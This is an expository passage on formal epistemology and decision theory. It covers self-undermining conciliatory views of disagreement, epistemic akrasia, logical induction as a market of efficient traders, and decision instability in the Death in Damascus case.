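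A harder problem arises when Ann and Ben disagree about the conciliatory rule itself. Suppose Ann's credence in the rule is 0.9. Ben, who is as good at philosophy as she is, has a credence of 0.1 in it and favours a steadfast rule, on which people should keep the credence they reached by assessing the evidence themselves. By her own rule, Ann should lower her credence in the rule to 0.5. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) points out that this is not yet a contradiction. Evidence is sometimes misleading, so the rule could be correct even if nobody can currently be confident of it.

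The conflict appears when Ann and Ben return to the weather. The conciliatory rule still requires a credence of 0.5 in rain. But Ann now thinks there is an even chance that the steadfast rule is correct, and on that rule she should have stayed at 0.9. If she weights the two prescriptions by her credence in each rule, she gets

New Cr(rain) = Cr(conciliatory rule) × 0.5 + Cr(steadfast rule) × 0.9 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

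Applying the conciliatory rule to itself gives Ann a reason to have a credence of 0.7 in rain, but the same rule requires 0.5, and she cannot have both credences.

She can also apply the weighting formula to her credence in the conciliatory rule. Her credence then goes from 0.5 to 0.7, to 0.62, to about 0.65, and eventually settles at about 0.64. Christensen credits Matt Weiner with noticing that such a series can have a stable end point. Strangely, the more confident Ann is that the conciliatory rule is correct, the more weight she gives to its prescription of 0.5, and so the less confident in it she becomes. Christensen blames the formula for this. The conciliatory rule only required Ann to lower her credence to 0.5, and she could have stopped there.

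### Elga's case for an exemption

Elga argued that any rule is incoherent if it sometimes calls for its own rejection. His argument concerns inductive methods, each of which assigns a state of belief to every course of experience. It develops Lewis's comparison with consumer magazines and draws on work by Hartry Field.

Suppose method M prescribes belief state X for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, method N prescribes belief state Y, and nobody can be in both states. Suppose M also requires anyone who sees lightning to drop M and follow N. Under M, someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow should be in state X, because M prescribes it directly, and also in state Y, because M required her to switch to N. She cannot comply with M. Elga concluded that no method can coherently recommend a competitor, meaning one that prescribes a different response to some possible later experience.

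A person's rule for handling disagreement is part of her inductive method, so if the rule calls for its own rejection, the method does too. A conciliationist might reply that Ann only becomes unsure of her rule and does not reject it. Elga answered that if her confidence in the rule changes partially, she should partially change how she responds to later disagreements, as when she moves from 0.5 to 0.7 about the rain. Her new way of responding still competes with the old one. He said that fully conciliatory views "stand refuted" and recommended partly conciliatory ones, on which people should give ground about the weather and many other matters but not about disagreement itself.

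This exemption looks ad hoc, because the right response to disagreement is hardly easier to judge than the weather. Elga replied that the exemption follows from a general requirement on fundamental methods, meaning methods whose use no other method governs or evaluates. He imagined a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* is rigorous about toasters and cars but has ranked itself first among consumer magazines for twenty-eight years. The editors can answer that it would be inconsistent to publish their advice on toasters as good advice while ranking contrary advice above it.

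The reply shows that a conciliatory rule needs some such exemption if Elga's argument is sound, but it gives Ann no evidence that her rule is correct. The steadfast rule passes the same test without an exemption, because disagreement never requires its followers to doubt it.

Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, adds that the exemption fits badly with the reasons for being conciliatory. Someone who adopts it will have only modest confidence in two-boxing, because experts disagree about Newcomb's problem, but she will be fully confident of an equally disputed claim about rationality. She would then have to explain how she found the truth when so many other epistemologists missed it. Christensen also notes that Elga's solution provides more than Lewis asked for. Immodesty concerns only the estimate a method yields of its own accuracy, and the method's user does not have to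 be confident that it is the rational one. So Ann could meet Lewis's condition while doubting that the conciliatory rule is true.

### Whether a person can doubt a rule and still follow it

In *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, Littlejohn (2019) disputes the comparison with the magazines. A shopper cannot follow both the advice to buy only toaster X and the advice to buy only toaster Y. But Ann can suspend judgement about both the conciliatory rule and the rain, as the rule requires. Littlejohn borrows John Austin's example of a utilitarian lover, who need not have the general good in mind when he kisses his mistress. Similarly, people can conform to a rule without believing that it is correct. Two requirements that seem to conflict do not make a rule incoherent if someone can satisfy both.

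The argument therefore needs a further premise, that someone who loses confidence in a rule should stop following it, at least in part. Littlejohn argues that this premise conflicts with another of Elga's assumptions, that Ann could rationally come to believe in a rival to the correct rule. Suppose that the conciliatory rule is correct, so Ann ought not to be steadfast, and that people are also required to follow whichever rule they believe in. If Ann believed that she ought to be steadfast, she would break the first requirement by being steadfast and the second by conciliating. She can avoid this only by not holding the belief, so Ben's disagreement cannot make it rational for her to hold it. One could reply that the correct rule changes to fit whatever a person rationally believes about it, but then there is no fixed conciliatory rule for Elga to refute.

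Littlejohn defends the rule against the charge of incoherence, but a conciliationist still has to choose between two responses. She can say that disagreement never makes it rational to believe in a rival rule, which is close to Elga's exemption, or that Ann should lose confidence in the rule and go on conciliating.

The second answer requires giving up the idea that Ann's credence in rain should be her best estimate of the rational credence, which is what the weighting formula is meant to calculate. Dorst (2021) gives an independent reason to give it up, proving in *Be modest* that even a much weaker principle leaves no room for doubt about what is rational. Under this principle, which he calls Step Away, a person who thinks her credence might be lower than the rational credence should also think it might be higher, and vice versa.

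Dorst's example is whether he likes lentils. Suppose Ann's credence that he does is 0.55, and she is certain that the rational credence is either 0.5 or 0.6. She satisfies Step Away because 0.55 is between those values. Now suppose the rational credence is 0.5. Step Away implies that a rational person would share Ann's certainty that it is one of the two values. That person's credence would be 0.5, so if they thought the rational credence might be 0.6, they would be at the bottom of their range and violate Step Away. They must therefore be certain that 0.5 is the rational credence. A similar argument applies if it is 0.6.

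It follows that if Ann is certain of Step Away, she should be certain that a rational person would have no doubts about which credences are rational. If she has such doubts herself, she has to be certain that she is irrational. Dorst thinks people can rationally be unsure how confident they ought to be, so he takes the theorem to show that Step Away is probably false. Principles that require people to match their credences to their estimate of the rational ones imply Step Away, so they would be false too. If so, Ann may keep her credence in rain at 0.5 even though she thinks the rational credence is either 0.5 or 0.9. She would then be at the edge of her range, thinking that her credence might be too low but is certainly not too high.

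### Epistemic akrasia

Suppose Ann meets several philosophers more able than she is who reject the conciliatory rule, and she comes to think the rule is probably false. If she still follows it in disagreements about the weather, she is forming beliefs in a way she thinks is probably irrational. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia. "Akrasia" is the Greek word for acting against one's own better judgement, as when someone smokes despite thinking she ought not to.

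Many philosophers hold that akratic beliefs cannot be rational because they make no sense from the believer's point of view. Agolli describes a further objection that akrasia seems to let people dismiss every warning about their reliability. Suppose the pilot stays confident that she has enough fuel but accepts that the gauge readings probably do not support this. She could combine the two beliefs and conclude that the readings happen to be misleading today.

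Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, a level-splitter, thinks that a belief can remain justified after a misleading warning, but she still criticises the person who keeps it. As Agolli explains, she thinks this person has a worse disposition than someone who defers to credible warnings. If 80 out of 100 warnings are accurate, someone who always defers gives up 20 sound conclusions to get rid of 80 faulty ones. It would be better to give up only the faulty ones, but people are not normally sensitive to mistakes they have failed to notice.

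Agolli argues that the process that decides which conclusions an AI agent keeps might respond to signs of sound reasoning that are not available to the process that assesses its reasoning. An agent with this ability might do better by keeping some conclusions that it judges to be unjustified. Whether a particular agent has this ability is an empirical question.

The defence of akrasia that Christensen examines does not depend on such an ability. He imagines a philosophy student, Modini, who takes evidence of her own fallibility into account. Thinking about Newcomb's problem alone, she has a credence of 0.95 that two-boxing is correct. She lowers it to 0.75 on learning that a little over 70 percent of decision theorists favour two-boxing and over 20 percent favour one-boxing. Then she meets senior students who she has good reason to think are better than her at questions about rationality.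 They say that rational people trust their own judgement and ignore evidence that they are fallible. Since she is modest, she comes to think they are probably right, but she keeps her credence in two-boxing at 0.75, which is irrational according to the theory she now favours.

Modini can say that she would rather be right than rational. If she ignored her own fallibility, she would expect her beliefs about disputed questions to be less accurate. Her credences make sense from her own point of view, and they can meet Lewis's condition. Christensen himself argued in 2022 that akrasia can be rational when people have reason to expect that the rational belief will differ from the accurate one.

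He now thinks this defence does not work in general, because philosophers also disagree about how to measure the accuracy of a credence. Suppose another student, Armod, is in the same position as Modini, but the senior students also favour measuring inaccuracy by absolute error instead of squared error. Armod modestly comes to think they are probably right about this too. He can then use his credence of 0.75 in two-boxing to compare the expected inaccuracy of that credence with that of the 0.95 he started from.

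| Credence in two-boxing | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 0.95 | 0.275 | 0.2275 |

His new credence does better than his old one by squared error but worse by the measure he now thinks is correct, so he cannot defend the new credence as more accurate. Christensen adds that a person who has never heard of either measure can also be right to lower her confidence.

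Christensen concludes that Armod's credence is rational and needs no such defence. Similarly, a person's credence in heads should match a coin's known bias even if she measures accuracy by absolute error. She only has to respond to the evidence, and need not consider how accurate her credences are. Evidence of hypoxia calls for less confidence because people with hypoxia often reach false conclusions, and someone who had no concept of rationality should respond to it the same way. By contrast, if Armod learns that his credence in two-boxing does not come from trusting his own judgement, he has no reason to change it, just as learning that a die is red gives no reason to change one's credence that it will land on two.

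This is convincing about the senior students' theory, which treats rationality as independence of mind. It is less clearly right if Ann's opponents hold the right-reasons view, on which a rational person believes what the original data support. If Ann thinks her credence of 0.5 in rain is irrational by that standard, she thinks the data support some other credence, and this seems relevant to whether it will rain. She can reply that she does not know which way to move, since she and Ben are equally likely to have read the data correctly. But then she is still giving Ben's reading the same weight as her own, and her opponents dispute that she should.

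### Treating one's own judgement as an instrument

The pilot's case is also difficult for Bayesians. Suppose that before take-off she has a high credence that she will have enough fuel, given certain gauge readings. Her credence should be just as high given those readings and a later attack of hypoxia, because the oxygen in her brain has no effect on the fuel in the tank. If she conditionalizes on everything she learns, she will stay confident after the warning. Conditionalizing is the plan with the highest expected accuracy by her prior credences, and she departs from it if she goes back to 0.5.

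Schoenfield contrasts this with learning that an instrument is faulty, which Bayesians can handle easily. Suppose an instrument reports either P or not-P, and has the same chance r of being correct whichever is true. Then

Cr(P | the instrument reports P) = Cr(P) × r / [Cr(P) × r + (1 − Cr(P)) × (1 − r)]

If Ann's prior credence in P is 0.5 and she believes the instrument is right 90 percent of the time, its report that P raises her credence to 0.9. If she then learns that it is right only half the time, the formula returns her credence to its prior value of 0.5, undoing the change the faulty report produced. If her prior credence had been 0.8, it would return to 0.8.

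Schoenfield argues that if "support" refers to what it is rational to believe, the pilot cannot treat her own reasoning as an instrument for telling whether the gauge readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. For the warning to bring her back to 0.5, she must have started with a credence of 0.5 that the readings support the conclusion and 0.5 that they support its opposite. Those who think she should give up her confidence usually accept a principle connecting her credence in a conclusion with her credence about what is rational. By such a principle, her credence that she has enough fuel, given the readings alone, should also be 0.5. But then the readings alone support neither answer. If she realises this, her credence that they support the conclusion should be close to 0, and she cannot sensibly go on to judge that they do.

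Schoenfield's alternative treats the pilot as uncertain about what she would conclude, not about what is rational. Schoenfield distinguishes a person's instantaneous credence, which she would report at once if asked, from her reflective credence, which she would reach after careful thought. Before the flight, the pilot's instantaneous credence that she will have enough fuel, given the readings, is 0.5, while her reflective credence is high. She learns her reflective credence by working through the figures. Normally she treats it as an expert opinion and becomes confident. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops trusting what she concludes in the air and goes back to 0.5. Her instantaneous credence follows conditionalization throughout.

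Her reflective credence does not, because during the flight she can no longer find out by reflection what she would have concluded on the ground. Schoenfield illustrates this with an odd kind of credence, the opinion a person would have if she read every piece of paper within reach. If someone moves a newspaper with a weather forecast out of her reach, this credence may change even though she has learned nothing.

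Schoenfield offers this only as a sketch of what real people do, so it does not show that an ideal reasoner should lose confidence after such a warning. It does explain how the pilot can learn something by thinking about gauge readings she already has. She finds out what she concludes on reflection and can treat that conclusion as evidence about the fuel.

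## Learning from one's own computation

Schoenfield's pilot becomes more confident by working through gauge readings she already has. Someone whose credences obeyed the probability axioms could not learn this way. If A implies B, the axioms require Cr(A) to be no higher than Cr(B), whether or not anyone has noticed the implication.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) discusses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because every sentence implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, she must be equally sure that it is false. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

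The well-known Dutch book argument for the axioms leads to the same requirement. According to this argument, a person's credences are irrational if a bookmaker could use them to set up bets on which that person is bound to lose money. Suppose Ann's credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.1, and the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can pay her 10 cents for a ticket that obliges her to pay $1 if it is a 7. She thinks this is a fair price, but she is bound to lose 90 cents. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor does not.

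### Good, Hacking and Garber

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, had raised the problem by 1950. He accepted that thinking for longer can change a person's probabilities without new evidence, and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. His proposal allows for Einstein's discovery about Mercury's orbit, but it doesn't specify how much an hour's calculation should change a credence.

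In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a different way to weaken the axioms, by tying them to what a person knows. Ann's credence in A may be higher than her credence in B until she knows that A implies B. She can therefore have a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 and revise it after doing the calculation. But she could also start with a credence of 0.999 for no reason. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule until someone proves an implication doesn't specify what a person's credences should be while she only suspects that the implication holds.

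Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that "theory T entails evidence E" could be treated as another sentence with its own credence, so that learning by thinking becomes ordinary conditionalization. Let X be the sentence that general relativity entails the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in the theory, 0.3 in X, and 0.15 in both. When he proves X, he can conditionalize on it, and his credence in the theory rises to 0.15 / 0.3, or 0.5.

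However, Garber's framework does not determine these numbers. If the physicist's credence in both the theory and X had been 0.03, proving X would have lowered his credence in the theory to 0.1. The framework also still requires him to be certain of every sentence, however long, that is true solely because of the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit Eells with finding flaws in both Hacking's and Garber's proposals.

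### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues provide one by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power. Their standard applies to a computable process that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language and revises these numbers daily. On any given day, a sentence's number is both the process's credence in it and the price in dollars at which anyone may buy or sell a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

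A second process slowly outputs theorems. On day n, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The prices are useful if they are high for sentences with long proofs and low for sentences with long refutations before the process reaches those proofs and refutations.

The bookmakers are programs called traders. Each day a trader issues a set of orders, which may depend on all prices up to and including that day's. Two restrictions apply:

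- The time a trader takes to write its orders for day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵⁰. This is what "efficient" means here.
- The orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader may buy less and less as a price approaches 80 cents, but it may not switch abruptly from buying to selling there.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible, because no one yet knows which sentences are true. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and assigns true to every theorem listed so far.

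Net worth in a world = cash received − cash paid + value in that world of the shares held (shares sold count as negative)

A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A process that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

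Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost before then is $4.50. From then on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is up 50 cents for each day it has traded. The trader exploits the prices because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses are bounded.

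A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The limit on losses matters because a reckless trader can also make unlimited profits. Suppose one buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100, then 1,000, and so on. It earns more each time, but the amount it could lose before each sale grows without limit, so the criterion permits prices that allow this.

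### What the criterion guarantees

The proofs of these guarantees all show that an efficient trader could exploit prices that lacked the guaranteed property. For instance, if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price. So the price of every sentence must eventually settle. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the settled prices obey the probability axioms and equal 1 for every theorem.

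A program could achieve the last of these results just by waiting for proofs, but logical inductors do more. If a program can efficiently write down a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1 as n grows, even if the proofs are enormously long. If the price were below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at that price, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and repeat.

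Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and Peano arithmetic can prove this for each input separately, by running the program, but not for all inputs at once. The probability an inductor assigns on day n to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" will approach 1 as n grows, perhaps centuries before the run on input n finishes. The probabilities it assigns to the three separate outputs will eventually sum to about 1, even while it cannot tell which output is correct.

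Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient method can find. If no such method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out digits of pi that are more or less likely to be a 7, then the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. This answers a question that Hacking left open. If the market kept a credence of 0.999 in such claims day after day for no reason, a trader could profit by selling.

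The prices of sentences that the axioms cannot settle remain strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit. If the price of such a sentence tended to 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but it would own more and more shares, and there would always be a plausible world in which each was worth $1.

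The theory also uses conditionalization. Like a conditional credence, the price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, but it is capped at 1. The cap is needed because early prices can be incoherent. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200 percent. Even so, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices conditional on B form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added. The daily price changes that result from computation do not come from conditionalization.

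### How the prices are constructed

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all efficient traders into one trader, which they call a trading firm, and then sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

1. The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a time limit that grows as a polynomial in n. If the program does not produce valid orders within the limit, it makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
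2. Each trader gets a separate account for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If a trader's orders could lose more than an account has left in some plausible world, the algorithm scales them down.
3. The algorithm adds the accounts together, giving the account of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Trader k joins on day k, so the firm includes only finitely many traders on any day.
4. It finds prices for day n at which the firm's orders gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

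The fourth step seems circular, since the orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on the orders. The solution uses a rule for adjusting each price:

Adjusted price = price + number of shares the firm would buy at that price, cut off at 0 and 1

Sales count as negative purchases. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, and neither kind of trade can make a profit.

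Suppose the firm orders 0.6 − x shares of a sentence when its price is x. The rule leaves a price of 60 cents unchanged, because the firm orders nothing at that price. If the firm orders one share whatever the price, the rule raises the price to $1. The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries sets of fractions in turn until it finds one that is close enough.

The firm can therefore never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1. If an efficient trader could exploit the prices, one of the firm's accounts would make unlimited gains without losing more than its budget. The firm holds a fixed share of that account and can lose at most $2 on its other accounts combined, so it would make unlimited gains too. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

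Like Schurz's meta-induction, the algorithm combines all its rivals and limits how far any one of them can outperform the combination. But it has to cover every efficient trader, and it may take arbitrarily long for the listed theorems to settle which trades were good.

### A sentence about its own price

Gödel showed how to write arithmetical sentences that refer to themselves. Since the inductor is a program, arithmetic can also describe its prices. So for each day n there is a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below p. If p is 0.8, the sentence means "my price today is below 80 cents".

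| Price on day n | Is the sentence true? | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | Yes | Buy | 30 cents |
| 79 cents | Yes | Buy | 21 cents |
| 80 cents | No | Sell | 80 cents |
| 90 cents | No | Sell | 90 cents |

Any price looks wrong, and if traders could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance their orders. Orders must therefore vary continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must do neither at some price in between.

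Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n tends to p as n grows. If the price were below 75 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on each of those days. A trader could then exploit the prices by repeatedly buying a share for less than 75 cents and making more than 25 cents once the theorem-lister had confirmed the price. If the price were above 85 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell instead. The same reasoning works for any margin, however small.

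Each sentence is still either true or false, depending on whether its price is just below 80 cents. The traders cannot exploit this, because their orders cannot change abruptly at 80 cents. If the price is just below 80 cents on four days in five, a trader who always buys gains about 20 cents on each of those days and loses about 80 cents on the fifth, so she breaks even. The theorems guarantee that the fraction of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 again and again.

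People could face the same problem. Suppose a scanner will read Ann's credence in the following claim at ten o'clock tomorrow: "When the scanner reads Ann's credence in this claim, it will be below 0.8." If she becomes sure that the claim is true, she has reason to think it false, and if she becomes sure that it is false, she has reason to think it true. The theorem suggests that her credence should end up so close to 0.8 that she cannot tell whether the reading will be below 0.8.

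### Deferring to later prices

A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to claims about its own future probabilities. Let f(n) be a day later than n that is not too hard to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probability for φₙ on day n and the probability it expects, on day n, to give φₙ on day f(n) differ by an amount that tends to 0 as n grows. This is a version of the reflection principle for an agent that learns by computing.

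The theorem holds because a gap between today's price and the expected later price would give traders a safe profit. Suppose φₙ costs 40 cents today but its expected price on day f(n) is 50 cents. A trader could buy φₙ for 40 cents and sell, for 50 cents, a contract that pays φₙ's price on day f(n). On that day, the trader could sell φₙ and use the money to settle the contract. It would keep the 10-cent difference whatever the later price was.

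The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, the inductor's credence in a sentence, given that its later credence will be above p, is at least p. To state this exactly, let I be a quantity that is 0 if the later price is p or lower, rises steadily as the price goes above p, and reaches 1 at p + δ for some small δ. Write φₙ as 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be an expectation calculated from the prices on day n. Then

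Eₙ(φₙ × I) ≥ p × Eₙ(I), with an error that tends to 0 as n grows

Suppose the inductor's price for a conjecture is 0.3, and Eₙ(I) is 0.2 when p is 0.9. Then Eₙ(φₙ × I) must be at least about 0.18. The inductor now considers the conjecture unlikely, but conditional on more computation raising its credence above 0.9, its current credence is already at least about 0.9. It treats its later credence as the opinion of a better-informed expert, much as the pilot normally treats the conclusion she reaches by careful thought.

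The gradual threshold allows for cases in which the inductor should not defer. One example is a sentence that is true if and only if its price on day f(n) is below 0.5. Conditional on that price being exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so today's conditional credence in it should be close to 0, not 0.5. A theorem with a sharp threshold would require the wrong credence. With a gradual threshold, the inductor can defer to its later prices in general and still predict that they will be slightly wrong about a paradox.

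The theorem concerns prices that the inductor will compute by following its own program. It doesn't settle what the pilot should do about hypoxia, because the warning gives her evidence that her reasoning in the air has departed from the method she trusted on the ground.

### Guarantees without deadlines

All these results describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a process is a logical inductor. Someone could replace a logical inductor's first million days of prices with nonsense, and it would still meet the criterion. So we can't tell whether to trust today's price just from knowing that the process is a logical inductor.

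There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would be within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. Another program could then decide whether any given sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price was still too low after the calculated day. One search or the other would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem settles below 1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so the first program can't exist.

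The convergence is also not uniform. For each pattern and margin of error, the prices are good enough after some day, but no single day works for every pattern. The proof of the construction implies that trader k, with a budget of b dollars, can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of $1, this limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader on the list and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth, so the hundredth trader could keep making money for a very long time without the prices violating the criterion.

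An inductor that is accurate in the long run can also look inaccurate for long stretches. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain digit of pi is even and all false if it is odd. If nobody can predict those digits efficiently, 0.5 is the right price for each sentence. Yet after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences the inductor has priced at 0.5 will be true.

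If a computable process has credences that are coherent in the limit, its credence cannot approach 1 for every true generalisation about all numbers, however many cases it checks. For example, an inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes confident that any particular search for a contradiction in the axioms will fail, but its credence that there is no contradiction at all does not approach 1. The algorithm also assigns credences without choosing what to think about or what to do, and it uses computing power very inefficiently.

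Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure whether logical induction solves the problem of old evidence that concerned Garber. They also acknowledge that how their algorithm updates its credences is not very transparent. The algorithm finds prices that balance the traders' orders, which gives little insight into why proving one lemma should make a particular conjecture more likely.

Critics object that the criterion is too weak to identify good reasoning. It requires only that no trader's profits grow without limit, and sets no limit on how long the prices take to correct a mistake. If the algorithm were changed to stop admitting traders after the first 10¹⁰⁰, it would no longer meet the criterion, so the theorems would no longer apply to it, but its prices would be the same for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. The criterion therefore can't be what makes the prices useful within a human lifetime. Similarly,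 a program that tried every fraction in an arbitrary order would eventually get as close as anyone liked to the solution of an equation, but this would not make it a good method.

Defenders reply that no method could offer uniform convergence. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million days, no observation in that time can show which is right. Bayesians have the same limitation, because the time they need to discover a true hypothesis depends on its prior probability. Defenders add that it was not obvious that any computable process could meet the criterion, and that the construction does limit how much each trader can win. The list could also put simpler traders first, just as many Bayesians give simpler hypotheses higher priors.

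The defenders are right that uniform convergence is too strong a requirement. But their comparison with priors also supports the critics, because the quality of the prices on any given day depends on the order of the traders, and the criterion allows any order. Conditionalization has the same weakness when it starts from the prior of Carnap's on which past observations don't change the probabilities of future ones. Logical induction shows that a computable process can learn from its own calculations and come to trust its later results, but someone who has to act today on one uncertain calculation also needs a reason to trust the particular inductor she is using.

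## Deliberation that changes the value of the options

An agent who reasons about what to do may learn what she is about to do. If her choice is evidence about her circumstances, this can change which option looks best. The agent choosing among a red, a green and a transparent box had this problem, because leaning towards the red box gave her reason to think the green one held more. That example involved only modest sums of money, but in the best-known case of this kind, each option looks disastrous as soon as the agent settles on it.

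### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the Death in Damascus example in 1978, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes their story. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, but Death's appointment book already listed Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day.

Suppose Ann is in the man's position and knows how the book works. Weeks ago, Death perfectly predicted where she would be tomorrow and wrote down the city. She will die if and only if she is in that city. Survival is worth 100 to her, death is worth 0, and the trip to Aleppo subtracts 10 from either.

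Ann cannot change the entry in the book, so under causal decision theory (CDT) she weights the two possible entries by her credences in them. Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Because she is sure the prediction is correct, p is also her credence that the entry is Aleppo.

Value of going to Aleppo = 100 × (1 − p) − 10 = 90 − 100p

Value of staying in Damascus = 100p

| Credence in going | Value of going | Value of staying | Better act |
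|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | Go |
| 0.2 | 70 | 20 | Go |
| 0.45 | 45 | 45 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 30 | 60 | Stay |
| 1 | −10 | 100 | Stay |

If Ann expects to stay, going looks much better. But as she becomes more inclined to go, she becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. If p is her probability that Death will be in Aleppo, the two options have equal value when 90 − 100p = 100p, so p = 0.45.

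The value of 45 includes the case in which Ann goes to Aleppo while the book says Damascus, though she is certain this will not happen. It doesn't predict how well she will do, since she knows she will die in either city. Evidential decision theory (EDT) leaves such cases out, so it values staying at 0 and going at −10, the outcomes of dying in each city. EDT therefore favours staying, whichever way she is leaning.

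### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable, meaning that the act still looks best when the agent supposes they have decided on it.

Option A is ratifiable if, given that the agent decides on A, doing A has at least as much expected utility as doing any alternative.

To apply this definition, the agent has to separate deciding from doing and consider deciding on A but then doing B, perhaps through a slip. Jeffrey used the idea to defend EDT in Newcomb's problem, as Arntzenius notes in *No Regrets* (2007). Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's decision with 95 percent reliability. If she decides to one-box, the opaque box is probably full. Taking it alone is then worth $950,000, but taking both would be worth $951,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she decides to two-box, taking both is worth $51,000 and taking only the opaque box is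 worth $50,000. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act, and an evidential decision theorist who insists on ratifiable acts will make the same choice as a causal one. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, lists ratification among several attempts to reconcile the two theories and reports that critics have argued that these attempts fail.

In Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. If Ann decides to go, going is worth −10 and staying is worth 100. If she decides to stay, staying is worth 0 and going is worth 90. Someone who may choose only ratifiable acts therefore cannot choose either one.

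Harper suggested tossing a coin. If the trip costs nothing and Death cannot predict the toss, letting the coin decide is ratifiable, because both cities then look equally safe. The coin would not help in Paul Weirich's version of the problem, in which Death hunts down anyone who randomises. Armendt also warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it.

### Revising credences until they settle

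Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a series of small changes of mind. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. She calculates the causal expected utility of each act from her current credences. She then averages these values, weighting each by her credence that she will perform the act. Skyrms called this average the status quo.
2. She raises her credence that she will perform the acts that are better than the status quo.
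3. She adjusts her credences about the world to match. Her new credence in each state K is the sum, over acts A, of New Cr(A) × Cr(K | A).

Skyrms said that a rule for the second step "seeks the good" if it raises the agent's credence only in acts better than the status quo, and raises her total credence in those acts. One such rule is

New Cr(A) = [k × Cr(A) + gain(A)] / [k + sum of the gains of all the acts]

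where gain(A) is the amount by which A is better than the status quo, or 0 if it is no better. A higher k means smaller steps.

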